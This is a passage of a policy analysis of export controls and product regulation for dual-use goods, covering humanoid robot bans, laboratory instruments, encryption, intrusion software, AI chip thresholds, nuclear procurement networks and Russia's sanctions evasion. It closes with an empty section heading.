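On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Chan (2026), in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, reports that the FCC cited cybersecurity, other national security risks and the danger of relying on foreign factories. China has about 85% of the world market for humanoids. The ban covers only new versions, so it does little about robots already in use.

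The ban's stated aims combine security with industrial policy. *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots* (Alper and Shepardson, 2026) describes an effort to protect the expansion of AI in the United States and bring key industries home. The cybersecurity concern plausibly includes espionage, since a robot with cameras and an internet connection could send recordings to its maker. But a Morningstar analyst told Chan that the ban also protects American developers from price competition, and doubted that it would materially slow China's progress.

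The ban's design fits a trade motive at least as well as a security one. It depends on where a robot is made, so it excludes secure foreign robots along with insecure ones. It would cover a new Chinese-made robot with American software but not an American-made robot that runs a Chinese open-weight model. The ban also does not reduce the risk of a robot falling on someone.

Rules against such injuries are developing more slowly. The Machinery Regulation will apply to humanoids sold in Europe, but manufacturers also need technical standards to show how to comply. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a Robot Magazine guide examined five texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots from ISO, the international standards body, and found that ISO had not yet published any of them. Only around 15,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025, so regulators have some time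 to set standards before the robots become common.

### Whole machines are easier to control than parts

Large machines meet most of the five conditions fairly well. Someone who wants an AI system to ram a crowd needs a vehicle, and vehicles are fairly easy to define in law. Cars have number plates, and a driverless fleet has an operator that regulators can locate and that could lose its business. Failures of control also matter less than they do with DNA, because a stolen robot may injure several people but can't copy itself.

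The main weakness of regulating these machines is that the rules can be bypassed. An AI system may be able to hire people for physical tasks, and a person can drive an ordinary car into a crowd. Small drones are harder to regulate than cars because they are cheap, easy to hide and possible to build at home. A homemade drone has no identification signal unless its builder adds one, and the builder can leave out any software limit on where it flies.

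Controlling the parts is difficult because motors, cameras and controllers also go into toys, electric bicycles and household appliances. A law that covered only motors above one kilowatt would apply to many lawnmowers and electric motorcycles, but not to a small drone with four motors of a few hundred watts each. Investigators have found ordinary foreign parts in Russian drones despite export controls.

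Checking every buyer would not help much either. Suppose people place ten million orders for small motors a year, and 1,000 of them are for harmful machines. A check that catches 90% of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 harmful orders and nearly 100,000 harmless ones. Officials would have to investigate about 111 harmless orders for every harmful one they caught, and 100 harmful orders would still get through.

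## Describing a dual-use item in law

Nearly every dual-use item presents the same problem as motors, because harmless buyers need it too. Officials who write export control lists deal with this in four main ways: a technical threshold, a clause about what the maker designed the item for, exemptions, and a catch-all for suspicious uses.

### How an entry works

Each entry on the US control list has a code, a description, the reasons for control and the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. Entry 3A233, reproduced in Base's *ECCN 3A233*, covers mass spectrometers, which sort atoms and molecules by weight. A machine is controlled if it can measure ions of 230 atomic mass units or more with a resolution better than 2 parts in 230. These thresholds fit the harm because uranium-235, which bombs need, and the much more common uranium-238 differ by three units, and a machine below the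 threshold would distinguish them poorly. An exporter can find both figures on the machine's specification sheet.

Drafters use the phrase "specially designed" when a numerical threshold can't describe an item. The US definition has two steps. The first covers items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the control list entry, as well as parts made for listed items. The second exempts some of those parts, such as ordinary screws and parts equivalent to those already used in unlisted products. It doesn't apply to complete machines. To apply the definition, a seller has to know the item's design history, which a customs officer can't learn by inspecting the item.

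Exemptions take out goods that the description covers but the drafters don't want to control. A catch-all instead adds goods that aren't on the list. Under US rules, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item, even a test tube, if they know the buyer will use it to make biological weapons. Knowing includes being aware that this use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by asking no questions. The government can also tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence, without making a general rule. A catch-all can cover items the drafters didn't foresee, but it depends on the exporter or the government knowing or suspecting how the item will be used.

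Officials can restrict named buyers instead of describing goods. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added 11 Chinese entities to its Entity List, including the AI developer Zhipu. Such a list needs no thresholds, but it doesn't include a company under a new name. The bureau tried to fix this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the bureau suspended the extension less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China.

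### The 2025 rule on laboratory instruments

On January 16, 2025, the day it listed Zhipu, the Bureau of Industry and Security also put new controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument, partly because of AI. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) uses all the drafting techniques of an ordinary control-list entry.

The first instrument is the flow cytometer, which passes cells through a laser beam and measures the light from each one. With more detectors, it can record more features of each cell. The new entry, 3A069, covers cytometers and cell sorters with 26 or more detectors or channels, as well as those "specially designed" for spectral analysis, which record a broad range of colours instead of a few separate bands. The second instrument is a mass spectrometer combined with liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture before the spectrometer measures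 the masses of its molecules. The entry covers these only if they are "specially designed" for top-down proteomics, which studies proteins without first cutting them into pieces.

Both instruments had been in entry 3A999, which required a licence for only a few destinations, such as Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea. Under 3A069, exporters need a licence for every country outside a group of close allies, though an exception covers some shipments. Officials review applications for China with a presumption of refusal. A companion entry controls the technology for developing or producing the instruments.

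The bureau was worried about how the instruments' data could be used. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), describes the machines as highly suitable for producing large, detailed biological datasets. According to the rule, countries of concern could use such data to train AI for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and possibly biological weapons. Restricting the instruments restricts the data indirectly. This approach has something in common with *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), which argues that export controls should concentrate on the data AI learns from. That data is distinctive to AI, the paper argues, while a law could not restrict AI's software or hardware without also restricting ordinary computing.

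The number of detectors is only indirectly related to the harm. The threshold for uranium follows from physics, but the bureau gives no reason why 26 detectors are dangerous and 25 are not. A laboratory with two smaller machines could run more samples and still build a large dataset, though with fewer measurements of each cell. Under the spectral clause, the maker of a spectral cytometer can't escape the entry by leaving out detectors. The clause on mass spectrometers is less clear. If a manufacturer sells one model for studying both whole and cut-up proteins, two honest exporters could disagree about whether it was "specially designed" for whole proteins.

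The exemption applies to instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices, and to some that don't need its authorisation. It covers much clinical equipment, but it depends on a machine's legal status rather than on what the machine can measure. A research cytometer in a hospital may therefore need a licence while an authorised one with similar detectors doesn't.

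The bureau expected exporters to file about 1,170 more licence applications a year, which would take them about 580 hours at an estimated 29.7 minutes each. That figure leaves out the work of determining whether "specially designed" applies and the sales lost while buyers wait.

### Objections to the rule, and what happened to it

The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, objected to the US licence requirement in *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025). One Chinese firm already offered a spectral cytometer with 64 channels, and another offered one with 38. Rival makers of mass spectrometers had factories in Singapore, Britain and the European Union, where, according to the council, the requirement didn't apply. The council also complained that the bureau hadn't consulted anyone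 in industry before the rule took effect.

The council wanted the bureau to suspend the rule and limit it to instruments that only American companies could supply. It also asked for an exception for hospitals and medical research, and for confirmation that companies could still repair and upgrade machines they had already sold. The council's members stand to lose sales, and the council doesn't show that the Chinese machines are as good as American ones. But if they are even roughly comparable, the entry describes the instruments well enough but doesn't meet the condition that there be no way around it. The council's argument implies raising the threshold above 64 channels, which would leave very little under control.

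Cytek Biosciences, a Californian maker of spectral cytometers, warned in its annual report for 2025 that the rule might significantly harm its sales, manufacturing and research. The harm isn't obvious so far, as in August 2026 Cytek Biosciences (2026) reported strong double-digit growth in instrument revenue in China. Cytek also makes instruments in Wuxi, near Shanghai, which may explain part of the growth, since machines built there don't have to be exported from the United States. US rules can still apply to foreign-made goods with enough American content, and to the technology that a factory abroad needs.

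The January 2025 text was an interim rule, which took effect before the bureau had read any comments. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025) reported that the White House budget office approved a final version on December 11, 2025. The final version's title added the word "software", so the bureau may have meant to widen the controls. But Miller & Chevalier's review of the period to June 2026 lists only the interim rule, which seems to still be in force.

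### Encryption in the 1990s

Software is harder to describe than a laboratory instrument because people can rewrite it quickly. Until 1996, the US State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition. From 1992, it let companies export mass-market programs fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

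The rule affected ordinary commerce. Netscape, whose browser many people used for their first online purchases, could offer 128-bit encryption in the United States but only a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers at research institutions to break a message protected by the export version in eight days. Foreign customers could see that the law had made an American product less secure than it could have been.

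In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, even if its code had already been published. In 1994, the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had computer code printed in the back. Officials told him that he could export the book, but that a disk with the same code was a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court ruled in his favour the next year, finding that the licensing scheme violated freedom of speech. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of Pretty Good Privacy, an American encryption program, and rebuilt the program without breaking the export rules.

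The government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. At the end of 1996, it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Officials dropped the recovery condition for 56-bit products that year. In January 2000, they let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

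The government took about eight years to correct its 40-bit arrangement for encryption exports. The controls did have a use, because weak exported encryption made foreign messages easier for American intelligence to read. But in 2015, long after the policy had changed, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

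Encryption has stayed on the list. The present entry, in the August 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still sets the threshold for the most common kind of encryption at 56 bits. Nearly all modern products exceed that, so whether a product is controlled now depends mostly on the exemptions. These cover bank equipment, many mobile phones and cordless phones with a range under 400 metres. Under a note to the entry, an exercise bike with a built-in web browser isn't controlled either. Unlike the cytometer entry, the encryption entry expressly covers encryption that is switched off when the product ships, unless the buyer needs a secure code from the maker to turn it on. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the controls just by disabling a function that the customer can easily restore.

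### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of the tools behind commercial spyware. Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold programs that let governments take over the phones and computers of journalists and dissidents. The states defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also be designed either to extract or change data, or to alter a program's normal path so that it carries out outside instructions.

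The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement put export controls on the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, because a victim who crossed a border with an infected laptop would then have been an exporter.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the code and an explanation to the company that can fix the flaw. The explanation may well count as controlled technology, and sending it to a company abroad is an export. In 2014, Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College and three colleagues argued more broadly that the definition of intrusion software described general techniques, and that legitimate software also changes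 how other programs run, for example to repair them without a restart.

Most American researchers noticed the entry in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put it into US law. The bureau received more than 250 comments. Google wrote that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws by email, in code reviews and sometimes in person. Phone-hacking contests, which pay researchers to reveal flaws to manufacturers, were also affected. That autumn, HP withdrew its sponsorship of one in Tokyo because of the legal difficulties.

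The bureau did not adopt its proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other states to renegotiate. Security specialists joined the US delegation. In December 2017, four years after the original decision, the states exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the control on operating tools to "command and control", and excluded software that only delivers updates the device's owner has authorised. The US version, which added an exception for many cybersecurity exports, did not take effect until March 2022.

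The entry did reach some of the firms it was meant for. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked documents exposed the company's customers. The drafters erred by describing a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Their correction depends on the purpose of the exchange, which an exporter can lie about. A later US entry, on equipment that extracts data from locked devices, was drafted more cautiously. It excludes debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and tools limited to "jail-breaking", which removes a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone.

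Even uncontroversial changes to control lists are slow. The Wassenaar states agreed on a set of revisions in December 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put them into US law ten months later, on October 18, 2023. Several AI developers would have replaced their best model in that time.

### Chips just below the line

A numerical threshold is much clearer than a phrase like "intrusion software", but it also makes it easier for engineers to design products that stay just under it. For example, the first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later the US removed the connection test and tightened the limits on processing, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

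The law defines a chip's processing performance as its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its processing performance is 296 × 8, or 2,368. One limit in the 2023 rule was 2,400. Another applied to less powerful chips with at least 3.2 points of performance per square millimetre, and the H20 has about 2.9.

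On this measure the H20 has only 15% of the performance of an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the 2023 rule came out. But the rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, and the H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A chip has to read a model's weights repeatedly to generate text, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. This made the H20 good at running large models, even though it was poor for training them.

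Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's imports of the H20 at almost $18 billion before the United States required a licence in April 2025. In processing performance, that was the same as about 220,000 H100s. At 15% of an H100 each, it implies nearly 1.5 million H20 chips. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips match about 1.75 million H100s, eight times as many. Whether the threshold held back China's computing power or barely touched it therefore depends on whether one is thinking of training or of use. (None of these imports were smuggled.)

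The government closed the gap with an "is informed" letter to Nvidia, which also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. The letter was much quicker than writing a new rule, but it came about 18 months after the 2023 rule. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

The bureau's next rule, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It followed President Trump's announcement in December that Nvidia could ship its stronger H200 to China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. Exporters may now ask for case-by-case review, instead of facing a presumption of denial, if a chip's processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, scores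 about 20,900. Officials seem to have set the processing limit just above an existing chip's score, after Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just below an earlier limit.

Three features of the 2026 rule make it harder to exploit. It measures memory as well as processing. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment, so officials don't have to rely on the seller's figures.

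The bureau has also tried reversing the burden of proof. Under another rule from January 2025, factories must presume that certain advanced chips are above the threshold unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for them, or the designer meets other criteria. The rule is aimed at customers who lie about what a chip can do, and it needs a lot of staff. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline in the scheme from that month to the end of the year, partly to give itself time to process applications.

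### Drafting an entry for a remote laboratory

Suppose a legislature wants to control one tool that an AI system could misuse, a cloud laboratory for biology. A first attempt might read:

> No laboratory may let an AI system run experiments remotely without supervision unless the laboratory has a licence.

A laboratory's containment level, meaning how well the building keeps germs in, is easy to check but is the wrong feature for defining which laboratories a law covers. The existing export-control entry 2B352, quoted in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Items controlled under ECCN 1A004, 2B351, 2B352, & 2D352 (Equipment)* (2025), covers complete facilities at the two highest containment levels. However, a laboratory with ordinary containment can put a dangerous sequence into cells, and would be much more likely to take orders from strangers.

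The first hard case is a university laboratory where software adjusts the temperature of a tank of yeast overnight. This is an AI system running an experiment without supervision, and nobody wants to license it. A limit of, say, 100 steps per experiment would exempt the yeast, but it would repeat the problem with the H20, because laboratories could sell experiments of 99 steps. The number of steps also has little to do with danger. It makes more sense to ask whether the experiment brings in anything new:

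> No laboratory may let an AI system start a remote experiment that introduces a new genetic sequence or organism, unless a person has approved the experiment or the laboratory has a licence.

This also makes supervision practical. If a laboratory starts 300 experiments a day and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take 100 hours. If one in 20 introduces something new, reviewing only those would take five hours.

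In the second case, a company's agent writes 200 experiments in a morning, and an employee approves them all without reading them. The company has complied, because the employee is a person. Another customer doesn't mention that an agent wrote the instructions, and the laboratory can't tell. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that AI has no distinctive components, which suggests that defining "AI system" wouldn't help the laboratory much. The entry should therefore cover every remote customer and require approval from someone who works for the laboratory. The January 2026 chip rule similarly requires a buyer in China to screen the people who use the chips remotely. Under such an entry, honest scientists who write their own instructions would also have to wait for a review.

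The third customer has one laboratory assemble some DNA and sends the tube to another, labelled "plasmid 7". The second laboratory approved a plasmid 7 last month, so its records show nothing new. The entry has to treat a sample as new until the laboratory knows what is in it. With a catch-all added, the final version might be:

> (1) A laboratory needs a licence to let a remote customer start an experiment that introduces a new genetic sequence or organism into living cells. (2) It needs no licence if a biosafety-trained member of its own staff has read the full instructions and materials list and has approved the experiment before it starts. (3) A sample from outside counts as new unless the laboratory has sequenced it or has proof that a DNA supplier screened it. (4) A laboratory needs a licence for any remote experiment if it knows, or the regulator has told it, that the work may contribute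 to a biological weapon.

The third paragraph is the weakest. A supplier's certificate shows that someone screened a sequence, but not that the tube contains it, so a determined customer could swap the contents unless the laboratory sequenced every sample.

The legislature could extend the entry to liquid-handling robots, which a refused customer might buy instead. But the entry would then cover standard equipment in hospitals and universities, much as the first entry on intrusion software covered the people who repair software.

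## Weapons components: nuclear programmes and Russia's war

Even a well-drafted entry fails if the goods it describes still reach forbidden buyers. Governments have tried for half a century to keep nuclear equipment from such buyers, and since 2022 they have tried to do the same with the electronics used in Russian missiles and drones.

### How suppliers control nuclear parts

A country that has uranium can make its own bomb material if it can get gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the uranium-235. Controls on bomb material alone would leave a large gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in 1975, keeps two lists. One covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as fissile material, reactors and centrifuge parts, and members should supply these only if the buyer accepts international inspections. The other, added in 1992, covers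 dual-use items such as precision machine tools and very strong steels. The group's rules are not a treaty. Each member applies them through its own export law, and other countries don't have to apply them.

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan acquired centrifuge designs in Europe, partly by theft, and began buying equipment for Pakistan's weapons programme. He took advantage of weak European and Japanese controls on dual-use equipment, according to The Dispatch (2021). A Dutch court convicted him, but he won his appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). When Pakistan moved to a faster centrifuge, Khan had surplus parts for the old one, which he sold abroad through many of the channels he had used for imports.

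Khan later admitted selling to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya placed the largest order, asking in the late 1990s for 10,000 of the faster machines. Each had about 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, calculate that the plant could have produced about 250 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs.

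The network spread the work so that few suppliers could tell what they were helping to build. A Malaysian company made 15% of the components. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African firm made the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges. The workshops sent their products to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which helped the network because companies in one member country could buy from another with almost no checks on the final use.

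Libya also ordered a workshop for making centrifuge parts, with machine tools and furnaces that came mostly from Europe, from the network. Much of this equipment could be good enough without being on the dual-use list, particularly because the network supplied detailed manufacturing instructions with it. In May 2004, after Khan's arrest, the group's members agreed to adopt catch-all rules for unlisted goods and to take account of goods whose specifications fell just below the thresholds. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the catch-all directly targeted one of the network's tactics.

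### Delayed, but not stopped

Controls did not stop Pakistan, which could reportedly build bombs from enriched uranium by 1984. It also had help from China, including a weapon design and some weapons-grade uranium. Iran bought designs and about 500 old centrifuges, which let it skip many difficult research steps. Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but the United States often put other interests in Pakistan first, and Pakistan's government protected him until 2004.

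The best evidence that controls cause delay comes from Libya. It bought its first centrifuges in 1997, and by the time it gave up its programme in December 2003 it had received many parts for the faster machines, but not enough to assemble even one. The network had not delivered any rotor tubes, which need an especially strong steel to spin without breaking. The South African firm had tried to make the rotors and failed. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that if Libya had continued, it could have assembled the plant in another four or five years, about a decade after its first purchase.

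Building a centrifuge is an extreme case of a harm that requires several items together, since 99 of the 100 parts are useless without the rotor. The number of machines needed also makes controls more effective. On Albright and Hinderstein's figures, 1,000 of the faster machines produce about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Suppose that controls had stopped 99% of Libya's million parts, and that the remaining 10,000 happened to make complete sets. Libya could then have built 100 machines, which would have taken ten years to produce enough material for a bomb.

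It is much harder to say how much of Libya's delay was due to export controls. Its industry was weak, and rotors are difficult to make even without legal restrictions. Intelligence work, rather than export licensing, led to the seizure of centrifuge parts on the ship BBC China in October 2003, and the search missed a consignment of Turkish parts that was on the same ship and went on to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein think that Iran and Libya would have been severely hindered without Khan, which suggests that ordinary suppliers were hard to use, but there is no way to test how either programme would have gone without the controls.

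Controls can also make it harder for a country to maintain its nuclear programme after it has the bomb. In 2006 Pakistan's programme still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes a more recent network in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that continues to buy for the programme through distributors and front companies. The network's success shows that buyers can evade the controls, but Pakistan would have little need for front companies if it could buy the goods openly.

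### Fifty types of goods for Russia's war

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that included the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan restricted a wide range of exports to Russia. It later designated goods under 50 customs codes as "common high-priority items", including computer chips, radio and navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

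The list's 50 codes tell companies and customs officers which goods to examine most carefully. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), explains that this is not a control list. Other lists already restrict the goods. The goods seem well chosen. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons recovered from battlefields and contributed half of the study, checked three types of missile and drone against the list and found that less than 10% of the parts were outside the codes.

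The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of these goods. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026) reports that the value of the imports fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level, although a country at war needs more of them. Direct exports from the coalition have almost disappeared, and China's share has risen from about 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

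China replaced only some of the coalition's sales. It took over nearly all sales of static converters, which change one form of electrical current into another. Its share of parts for radar, transmission and display equipment rose from 39% to 81%, but the value of its sales of those parts fell by more than half. For processors and some other chips, Hong Kong replaced the coalition's suppliers, which may mean that Western chips were still arriving indirectly.

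Computer-controlled machine tools and their components were the only group whose imports rose. Before the war Russia bought most of them from coalition countries, and it now depends on China. A country that can't rely on buying parts has good reason to buy the machines that make them, as Libya did with its workshop. A regulator who controls only finished components may therefore miss the most important purchase.

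### What a price premium measures

The price Russia pays is another possible measure of a control's effect, because suppliers can charge Russia more for the risk of sanctions or because it has few alternatives. Risinger and Hilgenstock report the difference as a percentage premium over what other buyers pay. In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300%, or about four times what China's other customers paid. Across all its suppliers, however, the premium was below 50% for most of the war.

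Both figures can be right even though China supplies most of the goods, because they compare Russia's prices with different baselines. Suppose China sells a part to other customers for $1, the average world price is $3, and Russia pays every supplier $4. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also got some of its most valuable imports from other countries fairly cheaply, including radio and navigation electronics at a discount.

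If the premium is real, quantity fell more than value. A buyer who spends half as much as before and pays 50% more per item gets a third as many items.

But a premium can have other causes. Russia was already paying China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because its factories wanted better models within the same customs code, or because it bought too little to get a good price. The premium also did not rise immediately after December 2023, when the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that export controls caused the premium or that it is statistically significant. They warn that the results depend heavily on how one treats extreme prices and combines goods counted in different units. Their figures for the premium on Chinese goods stop in August 2025 because later data are incomplete. The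 overall premium seems to have declined recently.

### Why earlier studies found almost no fall

Two earlier studies that used the KSE Institute's data found much smaller falls in imports. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, January 2024) found that imports in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-war level. Three months later, *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) put the fall at 2%. Hilgenstock worked on both studies and on the 2026 tracker, so a change of author does not explain the difference.

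The studies differ in the goods they count, the months they cover and the source of their data. The table includes two comparisons for all of 2023, derived from the monthly totals that Hilgenstock and colleagues published.

| Goods | Period | Compared with | Data | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 codes | January–October 2023 | January 2021–February 2022 | Russian customs records | −10% |
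| 50 codes | August 2022–December 2023 | January 2021–February 2022 | Russian customs records | −2% |
| 50 codes | All of 2023 | January 2021–February 2022 | Russian customs records | −4% |
| 50 codes | All of 2023 | January–September 2021 | Russian customs records | +13% |
| 50 codes | An extended period since the invasion | Pre-war level | Exports reported by Russia's trading partners | More than −50% |

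The baseline matters a great deal. Russia bought unusually large amounts in the last three months of 2021, apparently to build up stocks before the invasion. Leaving those months out of the comparison turns a fall of 4% into a rise of 13%. The choice of months matters too, because November and December 2023 were strong, and Bilousova and colleagues stopped at October. (Their 10% is itself uncertain. Their total of $8.77 billion for ten months implies a fall of about 15%.)

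None of this explains a fall of more than half, which is probably due mainly to a change in the data. The 2024 studies used records of individual shipments into Russia, but no complete set of these exists after 2023. The tracker relies instead on the exports to Russia that other countries report, and they have reason to under-report because the coalition may punish them for the trade. The UAE, which supplied about 5% of the goods in 2023, publishes no figures detailed enough to use. The figures from Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam have gaps.

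Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge in the April edition of their *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that this method systematically undercounts trade that evades the controls. When they compared the two kinds of data, China and Hong Kong seemed to be important sources of the difference. Trade has therefore moved from countries that report it well to countries that report it badly, so the figures would show a fall even if the goods had only changed route.

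For 2023, the shipment records are the better evidence, although they also contain errors. They show that imports fell by about 45% in the first five months after the invasion, then recovered almost completely in value. Imports may well have fallen again since then, as the United States put more pressure on banks and traders, but the size of any fall is unknown.

Bilousova and colleagues also studied a wider list of 485 more detailed codes for goods that matter to Russia's arms industry. Imports of these goods were still 29% below the pre-war level in 2023. Car parts, which make up a quarter of the list, may explain some of the difference. Russia may also have worked hardest to replace the goods it needed most, in which case controls will tend to leak most for the goods where leakage does the most damage.

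### How Western parts still reach the weapons

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, estimates that the embargo reduced the EU's direct exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93%. Countries that bought more of a product from the EU also sold more of it to Russia, but a 1% rise in imports from the EU typically went with a rise of only 0.02–0.03% in exports to Russia. Ito concludes that Russia mostly found other suppliers, and that re-exports of European goods played a smaller part.

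This seems to conflict with what investigators find in the weapons. By early 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented about 2,800 foreign parts, 95% of them from companies based in coalition countries and 72% from American ones. But an American company may have its chips made in Malaysia and sell them to a distributor in Hong Kong, so they never appear in the EU exports that Ito studied. In 2023, companies based in the coalition accounted for about 40% of Russia's imports of high-priority goods, while shipments from coalition territory made up less than 6%.

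Conflict Armament Research has sent manufacturers and others more than 1,500 requests to trace parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. It found no evidence that manufacturers had sold the parts directly to these countries in breach of sanctions. Diversion usually happened later, at a distributor or reseller. One European company, whose relay was in a North Korean missile, said it mass-produces the relay without serial numbers, sells it through several distributors and can't track later sales, including those online.

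The investigators' results also suggest that Russia can replace some foreign parts with its own. In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024, only 29% of the parts made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. That is only one missile, and cheap drones rely far more on foreign parts. Of the more than 1,400 parts whose brands the investigators could identify in 20 drones of the Iranian Shahed type, all but 15 were foreign. One drone recovered in April 2023 contained a Chinese converter made that January, so the part went from factory to battlefield in about three months. At that speed, an official who needs several weeks to trace a shipment will often be too late.

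Many of the trails led back to the same few large distributors, so they are a better place for checks than thousands of factories or small shops. Hayes proposes a rule that would require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use. British rules for unlisted goods currently apply only if the exporter knows of the use or the government has told them about it. He accepts that his rule would not reach parts made in countries that don't take part, which make many of the simpler parts.

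### Banks as enforcers

In 2023, Russia imported $12.5 billion worth of high-priority goods in more than a million transactions, an average of less than $12,500 each. No export control office could investigate them all. Hilgenstock and colleagues therefore propose that banks monitor this trade and block illegal payments.

Hilgenstock and colleagues argue that payments for restricted goods often pass through a coalition country's bank, even when the goods never enter a coalition country. The maker of the goods may have its account there, or the buyer may pay in dollars, which usually involves an American bank. Banks already employ specialists to look for front companies, hidden owners and unusual routes, because they face large fines if they fail to catch money launderers. To do the same for export controls, they would need information about the trade in restricted goods, clearer guidance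 from governments and fewer gaps in the rules on ownership. Hilgenstock and colleagues want manufacturers to adopt similar checks, with fines large enough to make them comply.

India provides some evidence that pressure on banks works. In 2023 it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of goods in one high-priority group, which includes navigation equipment and digital cameras. By August 2024, monthly sales had reached $137 million. The US Treasury had reportedly written to India's banking association in July to warn banks against handling such trade, and in September sales fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat. The timing is consistent with this, though a single rise and fall could have other causes, such as a few large orders.

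Banks know more about a payment than about the goods it buys. An invoice for "electronic parts" could be for parts of a toy or a missile, and a reseller can pay for both in one transfer. Buyers can also avoid Western banks. According to leaked emails, Russia paid partly in gold for Iranian help in building drones. Some banks help evade sanctions. In 2019, US prosecutors charged the Turkish state bank Halkbank over a scheme that passed off some Iranian transactions as purchases of food and medicine.

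### Buyers without a government behind them

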